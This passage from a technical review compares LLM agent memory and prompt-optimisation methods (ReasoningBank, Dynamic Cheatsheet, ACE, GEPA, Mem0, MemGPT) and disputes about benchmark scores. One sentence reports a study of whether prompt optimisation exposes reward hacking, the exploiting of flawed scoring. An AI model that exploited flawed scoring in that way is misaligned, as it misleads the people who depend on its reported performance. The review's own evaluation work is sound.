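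The main WebArena results for MaTTS use the parallel form with $k = 5$. Success rose from 48.8% to 51.8% with Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 53.9% to 56.3% with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 46.3% to 48.8% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. These figures count one randomly chosen run out of the five, so they measure the quality of the memory rather than the benefit of five attempts. But building that memory took five runs per task, or about 250,000 tokens at roughly 50,000 per run, for a gain of two or three points. Comparing these scores directly with those of agents that ran once would therefore be misleading.

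To compare agents fairly, Ouyang and colleagues gave each one five runs on the shopping site, using Gemini 2.5 Flash. For the "best of five" score, the same model reads all five trajectories and picks one as the best, without an answer key.

| Memory | One run per task | Random run out of five | Best of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.0 | – | 42.2 |
| Synapse | 40.6 | 41.2 | 44.4 |
| AWM | 44.4 | 45.5 | 47.6 |
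| ReasoningBank | 49.7 | 53.0 | 55.1 |

With equal numbers of runs, the agent with ReasoningBank scored 12.9 points higher than the agent without memory. A single run with ReasoningBank beat the best of five without it, so on this site extra attempts did not make up for the lack of memory. Sequential scaling gave similar results, with 54.5% at $k = 5$ for ReasoningBank, compared with 37.4% to 40.6% without memory. Sequential scaling helped more than parallel scaling when $k$ was small but then levelled off, probably because a second or third check of the same run finds little new.

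Comparing the runs raised the score less than the memory did. The best-of-five score was 55.1% when the model compared the five runs and 52.4% when the system wrote memory items from each run separately, a difference of about five tasks. For the sequential form, the scores were 54.5% and 51.9%.

The result changes if something can check the answers. Ouyang and colleagues also counted the tasks that at least one of the five runs solved, which is the score an agent would get if it could recognise a correct run. The no-memory agent reached 52.4% this way, more than the 49.7% that ReasoningBank got with one run, and MaTTS reached 62.1%. The 42.2% in the table is much lower than 52.4% because the model often failed to pick out the run that had worked. On tasks with a reliable check, such as code with good tests, five plain attempts may be a stronger baseline than one attempt with memory.

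Anyone reproducing these numbers should also check how the released scripts label outcomes. The code review *ReasoningBank* notes that the ordinary script treats a reward of 1 as success, while the scaling script treats a reward of 0 as success. The scripts may use different reward conventions. If they don't, the model would be looking for successful strategies in failed runs.

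## Rewriting the prompt itself (Dynamic Cheatsheet, ACE and GEPA)

ReasoningBank never edits a lesson, and by default it shows the agent lessons from only one past task. Other methods keep a single document of advice, put all or most of it into every prompt, and revise it as results come in. They don't use retrieval, so they can't fail to retrieve the right lesson. However, one bad revision can affect every later task.

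### Dynamic Cheatsheet

*Dynamic Cheatsheet* (Suzgun, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) gives a model a sheet of strategies and code snippets, which the model maintains as it works through a series of puzzles and exam questions. The evidence therefore concerns reasoning more than acting in an environment.

The cumulative version, DC-Cu, takes two steps per question:

$$\tilde{y}_i = \text{Gen}(x_i, M_i), \qquad M_{i+1} = \text{Cur}(M_i, x_i, \tilde{y}_i)$$

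The generator, Gen, answers question $x_i$ with the whole cheatsheet $M_i$ in its prompt. The curator, Cur, then reads the old sheet, the question and the answer, and writes a complete new sheet. Both are the same model with different prompts. The curator's job is to save what looks correct and reusable, fix or remove entries that turned out wrong or inferior, and keep the sheet compact. It has no answer key, so it has to judge the answer itself.

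The second version, DC-RS (retrieval and synthesis), updates the sheet before the generator answers. It fetches the three most similar past questions with the model's own answers, and the curator uses them to adapt the sheet to the current question.

The generator's prompt also tells the model to plan, check its work, and write Python code, which a program then runs. The plain baseline prompt only asks for an answer. Suzgun and colleagues therefore included a control that uses the full prompt with the words "(empty cheatsheet)" where the sheet would go. Another control pastes in the three similar past answers without curating them. Each cell shows accuracy in percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then for GPT-4o.

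| Task | Plain prompt | Empty sheet | Past answers | DC-Cu | DC-RS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 23.3 / 20.0 | 36.7 / 36.7 | 43.3 / 26.7 | 50.0 / 36.7 | 46.7 / 40.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 6.7 / 6.7 | 23.3 / 10.0 | 23.3 / 10.0 | 36.7 / 16.7 | 30.0 / 20.0 |
| AIME 2020–24 | 6.7 / 9.8 | 30.1 / 24.1 | 39.1 / 24.1 | 38.4 / 20.3 | 40.6 / 24.8 |
| Game of 24 | 12.0 / 10.0 | 10.0 / 19.0 | 11.0 / 6.0 | 14.0 / 93.0 | 14.0 / 99.0 |
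| Equation balancing | 44.8 / 50.0 | 56.4 / 88.0 | 60.4 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 97.8 / 99.2 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 59.6 / 57.1 | 60.1 / 57.1 | 63.6 / 55.1 | 61.1 / 58.1 | 68.7 / 57.1 |
| MMLU-Pro engineering | 61.2 / 53.2 | 57.2 / 51.6 | 65.2 / 48.8 | 66.8 / 44.0 | 67.6 / 51.2 |
| MMLU-Pro physics | 74.0 / 75.6 | 75.6 / 70.8 | 80.4 / 75.6 | 77.6 / 70.4 | 82.0 / 75.2 |

The best-known result is GPT-4o's rise from 10% to 99% on Game of 24, a puzzle that asks for an expression combining four numbers to make 24. For 7, 7, 8 and 11, one answer is 8 × (7 + 7 − 11). Early in the series, GPT-4o wrote a Python program that tries the possible combinations, and the curator saved it for the model to reuse. With an empty cheatsheet GPT-4o scored only 19%, so most of the gain came from memory. The case is extreme, though, because a single entry solves every task in the test. Claude kept doing the arithmetic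 without code and stayed at 14%.

The AIME gains came more from the prompt than from the memory. On the 133 problems from 2020 to 2024, Claude's accuracy rose from 6.7% to 40.6%, but it reached 30.1% with an empty cheatsheet. Memory therefore helped Claude solve about 14 more problems, and GPT-4o one more. On the MMLU-Pro questions, neither version of Dynamic Cheatsheet beat the plain prompt with GPT-4o.

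Suzgun and colleagues also tested a long-context baseline on the two 30-question AIME sets, using the same detailed prompt with every earlier question and answer pasted in. On AIME 2024, Claude scored 26.7% and GPT-4o 13.3%, both lower than with an empty cheatsheet. A majority vote over three answers didn't help Claude either.

Smaller models gained less. GPT-4o-mini did worse on AIME 2024 with either version than with the plain prompt, probably because it produced too few correct solutions to fill the sheet with good advice. The reasoning models DeepSeek R1 and o1 showed minimal or inconsistent gains, partly because their solutions were too long-winded to store usefully.

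### Context collapse

At each update, the curator has to write out every entry it keeps. Suzgun and colleagues saw models write a phrase such as "Previous content [...] preserved" in place of the old entries. The program saves whatever the model writes, so the next prompt contains that phrase instead of the entries.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Context Engineering*, recorded a more dramatic case, which they call context collapse. They ran Dynamic Cheatsheet on AppWorld, where the agent operates everyday apps by writing code. At step 60, the sheet held 18,282 tokens and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. The next rewrite cut the sheet to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% of the agent with no sheet.

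This is one run, so it doesn't show how often collapse happens. A program could easily prevent such a drastic loss by keeping the previous version and rejecting any rewrite that shrinks the sheet by more than some limit. Gradual loss is harder to detect. Zhang and colleagues describe a related tendency, brevity bias, in which repeated optimisation drifts toward short, generic instructions. In work on generating software tests, for example, optimisers kept producing something close to "Create unit tests to ensure methods behave as expected".

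### ACE: a playbook that changes one item at a time

ACE (Agentic Context Engineering) avoids full rewrites. Its document, called a playbook, is a list of bullets. Each bullet has an identifier, a short piece of advice, and two counters for how often it helped or harmed. One update takes four steps:

1. The **Generator** attempts the task with the playbook in its prompt and names the bullets it used.
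2. The **Reflector** reads the attempt and the feedback. It writes down the error, its root cause, what the agent should have done and the main lesson, and it tags the bullets as helpful, harmful or neutral.
3. The **Curator** compares the lesson with the playbook and writes only the bullets that are missing. In the published prompts, ADD is the only operation it can choose.
4. Ordinary code appends the new bullets and updates the counters. It also removes near-duplicates by comparing embeddings, either after every update or only once the playbook gets too long.

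*DeepEdu-F* (2026), a system for Vietnamese education that builds on ACE, gives the update as $P_{t+1} = \text{Apply}(P_t, \Delta_t)$, where $P_t$ is the playbook and $\Delta_t$ the set of edits. Because Apply is code, a bullet that isn't in $\Delta_t$ changes only through de-duplication or pruning.

The counters resemble ExpeL's, but a bullet's helpful count rises only when the Reflector decides that the bullet helped on a particular task. This is still a model's opinion, since ACE never runs the task without the bullet to compare. In *AgentStream* (2026), a benchmark for self-evolving agents, the ACE prompt includes the counts beside each bullet and tells the agent to prefer bullets with high helpful and low harmful counts.

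### ACE's results with and without labels

The main experiments used DeepSeek-V3.1 for all three roles. In the table, each pair shows the percentage of AppWorld tasks completed, then the percentage of scenarios (groups of related tasks) in which the agent completed every task. "Labels" means the method had access to correct solutions while learning.

| Agent | Labels | Normal test | Challenge test | Average |
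|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | – | 63.7 / 42.9 | 41.5 / 21.6 | 42.4 |
| GEPA, offline | yes | 64.9 / 44.6 | 46.0 / 30.2 | 46.4 |
| ACE, offline | yes | 76.2 / 64.3 | 57.3 / 39.6 | 59.4 |
| ACE, offline | no | 75.0 / 64.3 | 54.4 / 35.2 | 57.2 |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet, online | no | 65.5 / 58.9 | 52.3 / 30.8 | 51.9 |
| ACE, online | no | 69.6 / 53.6 | 66.0 / 48.9 | 59.5 |

Labels made little difference, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to feedback that is available without them, such as whether the code ran. The Reflector's published AppWorld prompt also has a slot for the task's unit-test report. Anyone reproducing the label-free condition should state whether they filled that slot, because a test report is close to a label.

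The online comparison favors ACE because its 59.5% comes from a version that had already built a playbook on the training tasks, according to the paper's ablation table. ACE averaged 56.1% when it started with an empty playbook. Dynamic Cheatsheet seems to have had no such warm-up, so a fairer comparison puts it about four points behind ACE instead of nearly eight.

A separate ablation supports itemised edits. ACE completed 76.2% of normal tasks when it edited single bullets and 67.3% when it rewrote its whole playbook at each update. The Reflector and the repeated passes over the training data mattered less. ACE still averaged 55.1% without both, so they account for only about four points of its 17-point gain.

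In FiNER, the model labels terms in financial filings with one of 139 types, and in Formula it calculates answers from financial data. The table shows how poor feedback affects accuracy, in percent, on both tasks.

| Method | Labels | FiNER | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | – | 70.7 | 67.5 |
| GEPA, offline | yes | 73.5 | 71.5 |
| ACE, offline | yes | 78.3 | 85.5 |
| ACE, offline | no | 71.1 | 83.0 |
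| Dynamic Cheatsheet, online | yes | 74.2 | 69.5 |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet, online | no | 68.3 | 62.5 |
| ACE, online | yes | 76.7 | 76.5 |
| ACE, online | no | 67.3 | 78.5 |

Without ground-truth labels, ACE's gain on FiNER disappeared offline, and online ACE performed worse than the baseline. The agent gets no error message when it mislabels a financial term, so the Reflector has little feedback to work with.

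Zhang and colleagues also tested ACE on FiNER with a Reflector instructed to give harmful advice at regular intervals. When every fifth update was harmful, ACE still scored 76.1%, compared with 71.1% when it had no labels but received no deliberately harmful advice. Occasional bad bullets therefore seem much less damaging than a lack of reliable feedback. This fits the tests of ReasoningBank's judge, where random errors also did little harm.

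Small differences in these tables may not be meaningful. Similarity thresholds of 50%, 70% and 90% for de-duplication gave FiNER scores of 77.0%, 73.9% and 78.6%. There is no obvious reason for the middle setting to be the worst, so scores probably vary by a few points between runs.

ACE also improved other models on AppWorld and finance tasks, though Llama-3.3-70B gained only 2.4 points on FiNER with labels. But in the APEX comparison, ACE trailed plain transcripts on WebArena.

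### What ACE costs

Online learning on FiNER cost $2.90 with ACE and $17.70 with Dynamic Cheatsheet, because ACE's Curator writes a few bullets while Dynamic Cheatsheet's curator writes a whole sheet.

On AppWorld, ACE used 39 million input tokens for offline learning, while GEPA used 204 million. But in this comparison Zhang and colleagues ran ACE for a single pass over the training tasks, with one round of reflection, while the main experiments allowed up to five of each. At the same rate, five passes would use nearly 200 million tokens, almost as many as GEPA.

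Using the finished playbook also costs more, because it increases the average model call from about 11,300 input tokens to 24,900. As with ExpRAG's stored runs, though, the provider can cache its computation on unchanged text and reuse it. When Zhang and colleagues tested this with GPT-5.1, 92% of ACE's input tokens came from the cache, which cut the input bill by 83% compared with paying full price for every token. The 83% isn't a comparison with the no-memory agent, whose prompts would also be partly cached.

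### GEPA: searching for a better prompt

Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, treat the prompt as something to optimise before the agent goes into use. GEPA (short for Genetic-Pareto) needs a set of training tasks, a set of validation tasks, and a function that scores each attempt and preferably explains the score in words. It starts with a pool containing one simple prompt, which it scores on every validation task. Then it repeats these steps until it has used up its budget of runs:

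1. Pick a prompt from the pool.
2. Run it on three random training tasks, and record the trajectories, scores and written feedback.
3. Show these to a model, which reflects on what went wrong and writes a new version of the prompt. The instruction for this step asks it to include niche, domain-specific facts that the agent may not have later.
4. Run the new prompt on the same three tasks. If its average score isn't higher, discard it.
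5. Otherwise, score it on every validation task and add it to the pool.

At the end, GEPA returns the prompt with the best average validation score. If a system uses several prompts, such as one to write a search query and one to summarise the results, GEPA revises them in turn. An optional step called Merge combines prompts from two branches of the search.

The "Pareto" in GEPA's name refers to the rule for picking a prompt in step 1. For each validation task, GEPA records which prompts have the top score. It drops any prompt that another one matches or beats on every task, then picks one of the rest with probability proportional to the number of tasks on which it has the top score.

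Suppose there are three validation tasks: a clean mug, a clean plate and a hot potato. Prompt A solves the mug and plate tasks, B solves only the potato task, and C solves only the mug task. GEPA drops C because A solves every task C solves. It then picks a prompt to revise, choosing A two-thirds of the time and B one-third. A greedy search would always revise A and might never use what B contains about heating. In a test with the small open model Qwen3 8B on four benchmarks, GEPA's selection rule gained 12.4 points over the starting prompt, while always revising the best prompt gained 6.1.

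### GEPA against reinforcement learning and MIPROv2

Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with two other optimisers. GRPO is a reinforcement-learning method that changes the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. MIPROv2 is a prompt optimiser that searches for a good combination of instructions and worked examples. The table shows each method's test scores with Qwen3 8B and the number of runs it used. GRPO used 24,000 runs on every benchmark.

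| Benchmark | Start | GRPO | MIPROv2 | GEPA | GEPA's runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 42.3 | 43.3 | 55.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 36.2 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| HoVer (checking claims) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 47.3 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| PUPA (protecting private data) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 81.6 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| AIME 2025 | 27.3 | 38.0 | 20.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 46.6 | 52.0 | 1,839 |
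| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 47.8 | 54.9 | 3,936 |

GEPA beat GRPO on five of the six benchmarks. The claim that it needed up to 35 times fewer runs than GRPO is based on IFBench and only the 678 runs GEPA had made when it found its best prompt, though its search continued to 3,593 runs. Over the full budgets, GEPA used about six times fewer runs than GRPO.

The result doesn't show that prompt optimisation beats reinforcement learning in general. GRPO barely improved on HotpotQA here, and it beat GEPA on AIME. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) tests whether GEPA can reveal the tricks models learn to exploit flawed scoring, and GEPA tended to do worse than reinforcement learning in those tests. One suggested reason is that GEPA makes a few large changes to the prompt, while reinforcement learning makes many small changes to the weights and so explores more.

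The comparison with MIPROv2 is better controlled, because Agrawal and colleagues gave both methods nearly the same number of runs on each benchmark. With GPT-4.1 mini, the average rose from 53.0 to 58.7 with MIPROv2 and to 65.2 with GEPA. GEPA's prompts were up to 9.2 times shorter, since MIPROv2's contain worked examples. Merge raised GPT-4.1 mini's average but lowered Qwen3 8B's, mainly because Qwen3 8B's IFBench score fell to 28.2, well below the starting prompt's score.

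None of these six benchmarks involves a long series of actions in an environment. On AppWorld, Zhang and colleagues measured a gain of only 4.0 points from GEPA, but they were promoting their own method, ACE. The GEPA prompt they print also lacks the three worked examples in the other agents' prompts, which may have lowered its score. The prompt shows little sign of brevity bias, as it has separate blocks of advice on splitting bills, organising files and making playlists. Some of the advice is too specific, such as sending files from March to a folder for Rome, which looks like a detail from one training task.

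### Optimising before use or learning during use

GEPA is the only one of the three methods that checks whether a revision raises the score before adopting it. Dynamic Cheatsheet and ACE save each revision without this check. ACE skips it even in offline mode, which is one reason it uses fewer tokens than GEPA. In GEPA's AppWorld run, validation used 139 million of the 204 million input tokens.

The check is possible only if the developer has, in advance, suitable tasks and a way to score them. For HotpotQA, GEPA had 150 training and 300 validation questions. The check also assumes that future tasks will resemble these, because GEPA stops learning once it returns its prompt, whereas an online memory can keep adapting as the tasks change.

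Comparisons of the two kinds of method therefore have to account for the training data. A GEPA-optimised agent that starts a test after 4,000 scored runs has a large advantage over an agent that starts with an empty cheatsheet. A fairer test would let the online method process the same training tasks first, as ACE's warm-up did, and report how many runs and tokens each method used before testing.

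GEPA can also run directly on the tasks to be solved, using them as both the training and the validation set, as Agrawal and colleagues did with code for specialised chips. The search is meant to overfit those tasks, so its scores aren't comparable with results on held-out tasks.

### After the mug run

The failed coffee-machine run would change the prompt differently under each method (the wording is invented).

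In Dynamic Cheatsheet's DC-Cu variant, the curator reads the goal and the 31 actions and rewrites the sheet. It may add "If the goal asks for a clean object, wash it before placing it." The same rewrite may shorten or drop an unrelated entry about desk lamps. In Suzgun and colleagues' design, the curator gets no success signal, so it has to infer that the run failed. DC-RS would instead revise the sheet at the next task, if the mug run was among the three past runs most similar to that task.

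**ACE.** The Reflector receives the run and the word "failed." Suppose the agent had followed bullet 7, "Once you hold the object, go straight to its destination." The Reflector tags the bullet as harmful, which raises its harmful count from 0 to 1. The Curator adds bullet 12, "Check whether the goal asks for a clean, hot or cool object, and change its state before placing it." The lamp bullet and the text of bullet 7 stay the same. Bullets 7 and 12 now conflict, so the agent has to decide between them.

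**GEPA.** If the mug task is one of the three training tasks in a round, the reflection model reads the failed run and proposes a new prompt with a line about washing. GEPA reruns all three tasks and keeps the new prompt only if the average score rises. If the mug task is in the validation set, GEPA uses the task's score, but the reflection model never reads the run. If the failure happens after optimisation, the prompt stays the same until somebody runs GEPA again.

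### When one document is enough

A single document works best when tasks have a lot in common. One program solved Game of 24, and AWM needed only about seven workflows per website. Zhang and colleagues concede that short, high-level instructions are enough for HotpotQA, and that long playbooks help mainly on tasks that require detailed domain knowledge or complicated tools.

*Agentic Context Engineering* (ACE) argues that models, unlike people, do better with long and detailed advice and can pick out the relevant parts. Its results support this only partly. On FiNER, ACE scored 78.6% with the playbook capped at 10,000 tokens, 78.4% at 50,000 and 78.3% at 100,000. Either pruning removed nothing useful, or the playbook rarely reached the larger limits. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) lets an agent revise both the document and the procedure for building it. The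 resulting documents ranged from 1,500 to 86,000 tokens depending on the task, so no single length suits every task.

A document can hold less than a model's advertised context window suggests. *Context Engineering* (2026) cites tests by Paulsen on 18 models, in which the usable window was significantly smaller than the advertised one.

A long prompt can also be a sign of overfitting. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026) ran GEPA on two successive sets of tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line work. The prompt grew from 5 lines to 103 after the first set and 195 after the second. The added text, which led to negative transfer, consisted of named lessons for individual tasks, and some lessons seemed to contain details copied from the tasks.

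Even when a single document fits in the context window, a rule that helps one family of tasks may harm another, because the agent reads the whole document for every task. *RIZZ* (2026) therefore keeps separate playbooks for narrow groups of tasks, for families of tasks and for all tasks, and requires evidence from several groups before it promotes a rule to a broader playbook. The system then needs a form of retrieval again, to match each new task to the right playbook.

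## Storing facts from conversations (Mem0)

The methods so far store advice on how to do a task. Mem0 stores facts from conversations, such as where a user lives or what she won't eat, so that an assistant can use them weeks later. It is a commercial product with an open-source version. Researchers often run it as a baseline beside ExpeL or ReasoningBank, although it was built and tested for recalling facts from conversations.

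### From a message to a stored fact

The original design of *Mem0* (Chhikara, Khant and colleagues, 2025) runs whenever a new pair of messages arrives, usually a user message and the assistant's reply.

In the extraction phase, a model receives this prompt:

$$P = (S, \{m_{t-w}, \dots, m_{t-2}\}, m_{t-1}, m_t)$$

Here $m$ stands for a message, not a memory entry. $S$ is a summary of the whole conversation, the set in the middle holds the most recent earlier messages ($w = 10$ in the experiments), and the last two items are the new pair. The model extracts a list of short candidate facts from the new pair only, using the rest of the prompt to interpret it. For example, if the user writes "we moved there last month", the city's name may appear only in an earlier message. A separate process updates the summary from time to time, so extraction doesn't have to wait for it.

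In the update phase, the system takes the candidate facts one at a time. Embedding retrieval fetches the ten most similar facts in the store, and the model compares them with the candidate and picks one of four operations:

- **ADD** stores the candidate as a new memory.
- **UPDATE** adds complementary detail to an existing memory.
- **DELETE** removes a memory that the candidate contradicts.
- **NOOP** changes nothing, because the store already holds the fact or the fact is irrelevant.

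ExpeL's model chooses from a similar list of edits, but it bases them on runs that failed or succeeded. Mem0 has no success signal and stores facts because someone said them in a conversation.

When a question arrives, the system searches the store and puts the matching facts, with their timestamps, into the prompt. The published prompt instructs the model to trust the most recent memory if two conflict, and to turn phrases like "last year" into actual dates.

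Chhikara and colleagues also built a graph variant, which stores people, places and events as nodes and the relations between them as labelled links. One model call finds the entities in a message and another proposes the relations. The system reuses an existing node if its embedding is close enough to the new entity's, and otherwise creates one. When a new relation conflicts with an old one, a model can mark the old one as invalid. The system keeps invalid relations so that it can still answer questions about the past.

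### A user who moves city

Suppose the store contains "Lives in New York", and the user writes "We've moved to San Francisco. Can you find me a dentist?" The model extracts two candidate facts, "Lives in San Francisco" and "Is looking for a dentist". The second is new, so the model adds it. For the first, the search returns "Lives in New York", and the result depends on which operation the model picks.

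| Operation | What the store holds about her home afterwards |
|---|---|
| ADD | Both cities, with different timestamps |
| UPDATE | San Francisco, in place of New York |
| DELETE | Nothing, unless the model also adds the new city |
| NOOP | New York only |

The DELETE row follows the published pseudocode, which classes a contradiction as DELETE and removes the old memory without storing the new fact. It also makes an UPDATE only if the new fact contains more information than the old one, and "Lives in San Francisco" doesn't obviously contain more than "Lives in New York". Anyone who implements Mem0 from the paper has to fix this case. The graph variant marks the user's link to New York as invalid and adds a link to San Francisco, so it keeps both cities.

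### The version that ships in 2026

Mem0's product no longer uses the UPDATE and DELETE operations. *Introducing The Token-Efficient Memory Algorithm* (2026) describes a redesign from April 2026, in which one model call extracts facts and the system only adds them. The company made the change because the old version's second model call was slow, overwriting sometimes erased important parts of the original fact, and deletion sometimes removed information a later question needed. In its example, a user moves from New York to San Francisco, and the new version keeps both facts so that an assistant can work out that "your old neighborhood" means New York.

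Mem0 now relies more on retrieval, which combines embedding similarity, keyword matching and matching on entities such as names and places. The September 2026 release of the software package, listed on Mem0's download page, still only adds memories, but it also ranks them by date to help return the current fact for questions about the present. However, an old fact can still turn up alongside a newer one, according to Mem0's *LoCoMo, LongMemEval & BEAM Leaderboard* (2026).

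"Mem0" in a results table can therefore mean two quite different systems. The open-source package also lacks some of the optimisations in the paid platform, which produced the company's published scores. For those scores, the platform retrieved up to 200 memories per question, while the example code on the download page retrieves three, so a researcher who copies the example will test a much weaker system.

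### Linked notes and paged memory

A-MEM (Xu, Mei and colleagues, 2025) stores notes and the links between them. Each note contains the original text of an interaction, a timestamp, and keywords, tags and a short description that a model writes. For retrieval, the system embeds all this text together and returns the notes closest to the query, usually ten. Whenever a note arrives, the system finds its nearest neighbours, and a model decides which ones to link to it and whether to rewrite their descriptions, keywords and tags. The original text stays the same, so after the move to San Francisco, the New York note would keep its wording but might gain a description such as "former home". According to *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026), the released code makes two model calls per note, one of which handles both linking and rewriting.

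*MemGPT* (Packer, Wooders et al., 2023) borrows its design from operating systems, which move data between fast memory and disk. The prompt has a fixed-size block for important facts and a queue of recent messages. Outside the prompt, one database keeps every message and another keeps any text the model chooses to save. The model retrieves information by calling search functions, repeatedly if needed. It also edits its own memory, for example by changing "New York" to "San Francisco" in the block of facts. When the prompt reaches about 70% of the context window, the program warns the model to save anything important. When the window is full, the program replaces about half the messages in the queue with a summary, but the model can still search for the originals.

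MemGPT's best-known result comes from questions about five earlier chat sessions. GPT-4 answered 32.1% of them correctly alone and 92.5% with MemGPT. However, GPT-4 alone saw only a lossy summary of the sessions, while MemGPT could search all of them. Each session had roughly a dozen messages, and Packer and colleagues estimate that GPT-4's window held about 140, so a long-context baseline would have been possible, but they don't report one for this task.

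### Results on LoCoMo

Most of these systems report results on the LoCoMo benchmark. To build it, its makers had two LLM-powered agents, each with an invented personality and a timeline of life events, talk to each other over many sessions, and people then corrected the inconsistencies (*Hippocampus*, 2026). The usual test set has 10 conversations of about 27 sessions each and 1,540 questions (*AMA*, 2026). Of the questions, 841 need a single fact, 282 need facts from several places, 321 concern dates or order, and 96 also need general knowledge. A fifth category, questions with no answer, is usually left out.

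Chhikara and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini for all operations in their system. An LLM judge marked each answer right or wrong against the answer key, and they averaged ten runs. They chose a judge because an answer like "Alice is born in July" scores high on word overlap even when the right answer is March. Response times are in seconds, and 95% of responses were faster than the figure in the last column. The token column counts only the conversation text or memories that the model read to answer one question.

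| Method | Accuracy (%) | Tokens | Median time | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole conversation | 72.9 | 26,031 | 9.9 | 17.1 |
| Mem0, graph variant | 68.4 | 3,616 | 1.1 | 2.6 |
| Mem0 | 66.9 | 1,764 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| Zep | 66.0 | 3,911 | 1.3 | 2.9 |
| Best plain retrieval (two 256-token chunks) | 61.0 | 512 | 0.8 | 1.9 |
| LangMem | 58.1 | 127 | 18.5 | 60.4 |
| ChatGPT's memory feature | 52.9 | 4,437 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
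| A-MEM | 48.4 | 2,520 | 1.4 | 4.4 |

The long-context baseline was the most accurate, answering about 93 more questions correctly than Mem0 and 69 more than the graph variant. Mem0 was faster, with a median response time under a second, and used 93% fewer prompt tokens.

The token saving doesn't count the model calls needed to build the memory. By the paper's description, a conversation of 600 messages takes around 300 extraction calls, plus a decision on every candidate fact. The saving makes up for these calls if users ask many questions, and here each conversation came with about 150. The spread between runs was at most 0.23 points for any method, but every run used the same ten conversations, so it shows little about whether the ranking would hold on others.

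The paper's breakdown by question type is unreliable, because the names of the types seem to be mixed up. The overall scores should equal the average of the four type scores, weighted by the number of questions. With *AMA*'s counts, Mem0's average comes to 62.1%, not the reported 66.9%. If the score labelled "open-domain" belongs to the 841 single-fact questions, "single-hop" to the 282 multi-fact ones and "multi-hop" to the 96 general-knowledge ones, the average is 66.88%, which matches the reported score. The same swap also reproduces the overall scores of the graph variant, Zep and A-MEM to two decimal places. On this reading, the graph variant's lead comes mostly from single-fact questions (75.7% against 72.9%), and it did slightly worse than basic Mem0 on questions that combine facts, where one might expect a graph to help.

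A-MEM does much better in its own paper. With GPT-4o-mini, Xu and colleagues found that it beat giving the model the whole conversation in all four categories of answerable questions, though by two points or less in two of them. They measured word overlap instead of using a judge, which may explain part of the disagreement. On unanswerable questions, which Chhikara and colleagues excluded, A-MEM did much worse than the whole conversation (50.0 against 69.2).

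### The dispute between Mem0 and Zep

Zep is a competing product that stores facts in a graph, with dates that show when each fact was true. Zep's *Lies, Damn Lies, & Statistics* disputed the 66.0% score that Mem0's paper reported for Zep. It argued that the test gave both speakers the user role, so the graph treated them as one person, and put timestamps in the message text instead of Zep's timestamp field. It also argued that the test ran searches one after another instead of in parallel, which made Zep look slower.

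The two companies have published these LoCoMo accuracies since then, in percent:

| Source | Mem0 | Zep |
|---|---|---|
| Mem0's 2025 paper | 66.9 (graph: 68.4) | 66.0 |
| Zep's reply, first version | – | 84 |
| Mem0's recalculation of that reply | – | 58.4 |
| Zep's reply, corrected | – | 75.1 |
| Mem0's 2026 pages | 91.6 or 92.5 | – |
| Zep's 2026 comparison | 91.6 | 94.7 |

The recalculated 58.4% comes from a summary of the dispute by the software company Atlan. Zep has since admitted miscalculating its first score. Its corrected score is 6.7 points above Mem0's best 2025 result, but only 2.2 points above the long-context baseline.

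Neither Mem0 nor Zep is a neutral judge, and there is little outside evidence. The memory company ByteRover lists 66.9% for Mem0 and 75.1% for Zep. Mem0's leaderboard page presents these figures as results of ByteRover's own test, but they match the two companies' 2025 scores to the decimal, so ByteRover may have copied them. Hebb Mind's *LoCoMo*, from a competing project, reports that the public test code doesn't reproduce Mem0's 91.6% score.

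Mem0's leaderboard page attributes score differences to the judge, the answering model and the steps after retrieval. The amount of text in the prompt also matters. The 2026 version puts nearly 7,000 tokens into each prompt, about a quarter of the average conversation. That is four times as many as in 2025, though Mem0's *State of AI Agent Memory 2026* (2026) warns that the two years' token counts measure different things.

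The benchmark can't separate scores this high. *We audited LoCoMo* (penfieldlabs, 2026) found errors in 99 of the 1,540 reference answers. One names a Ferrari model that appears only in the search terms for a stock photo, not in the conversation. A perfect system should therefore score about 93.6%, which is less than Zep now claims. The audit also tested the usual judge, GPT-4o-mini, on deliberately wrong answers about the right topic, and the judge accepted 62.8% of them. It caught wrong names and dates about 89% of the time but let vague answers through. This is consistent with the judge prompt in Mem0's paper, which tells the judge to grade generously and accept any answer that "touches on the same topic" as the reference.

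Letta, the company founded by MemGPT's makers, tried a much simpler agent. In Letta's *Benchmarking AI Agent Memory* (2025), a GPT-4o-mini agent searches conversations stored as files until it decides to answer. The software also embeds the files so that the agent can search by meaning. The agent scored 74.0% on LoCoMo, above the 68.4% of Mem0's graph variant, probably mainly because it can write its own queries and search again, whereas the 2025 version of Mem0 searched once. The result still suggests that careful extraction of facts adds little on LoCoMo, where the full text is short enough to search or read.

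Letta also complained that it couldn't see how Mem0 had run MemGPT on the benchmark. Mem0 probably didn't run it, since the MemGPT scores in its paper are identical to those in Xu and colleagues' table.

### LongMemEval and MemoryAgentBench

LongMemEval tests chat assistants with 500 questions about past conversations. Some ask for a single detail, and others require the assistant to combine several sessions, reason about dates, or track facts that changed. The rest ask about events that never came up, and the assistant should decline to answer them. Each question comes with a chat history of about 115,000 tokens in the smaller version and about 500 sessions in the larger one.

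Mem0 reports 94.4% for its new version and 67.8% for the old one. The largest gain, from 46.4% to 98.2%, was on questions about what the assistant had said, which the old version often ignored. Mem0 also lists Zep at 71.2%, but that score comes from a different setup. As penfieldlabs points out, the benchmark's smaller version fits inside many current context windows, so any comparison should include a long-context baseline.

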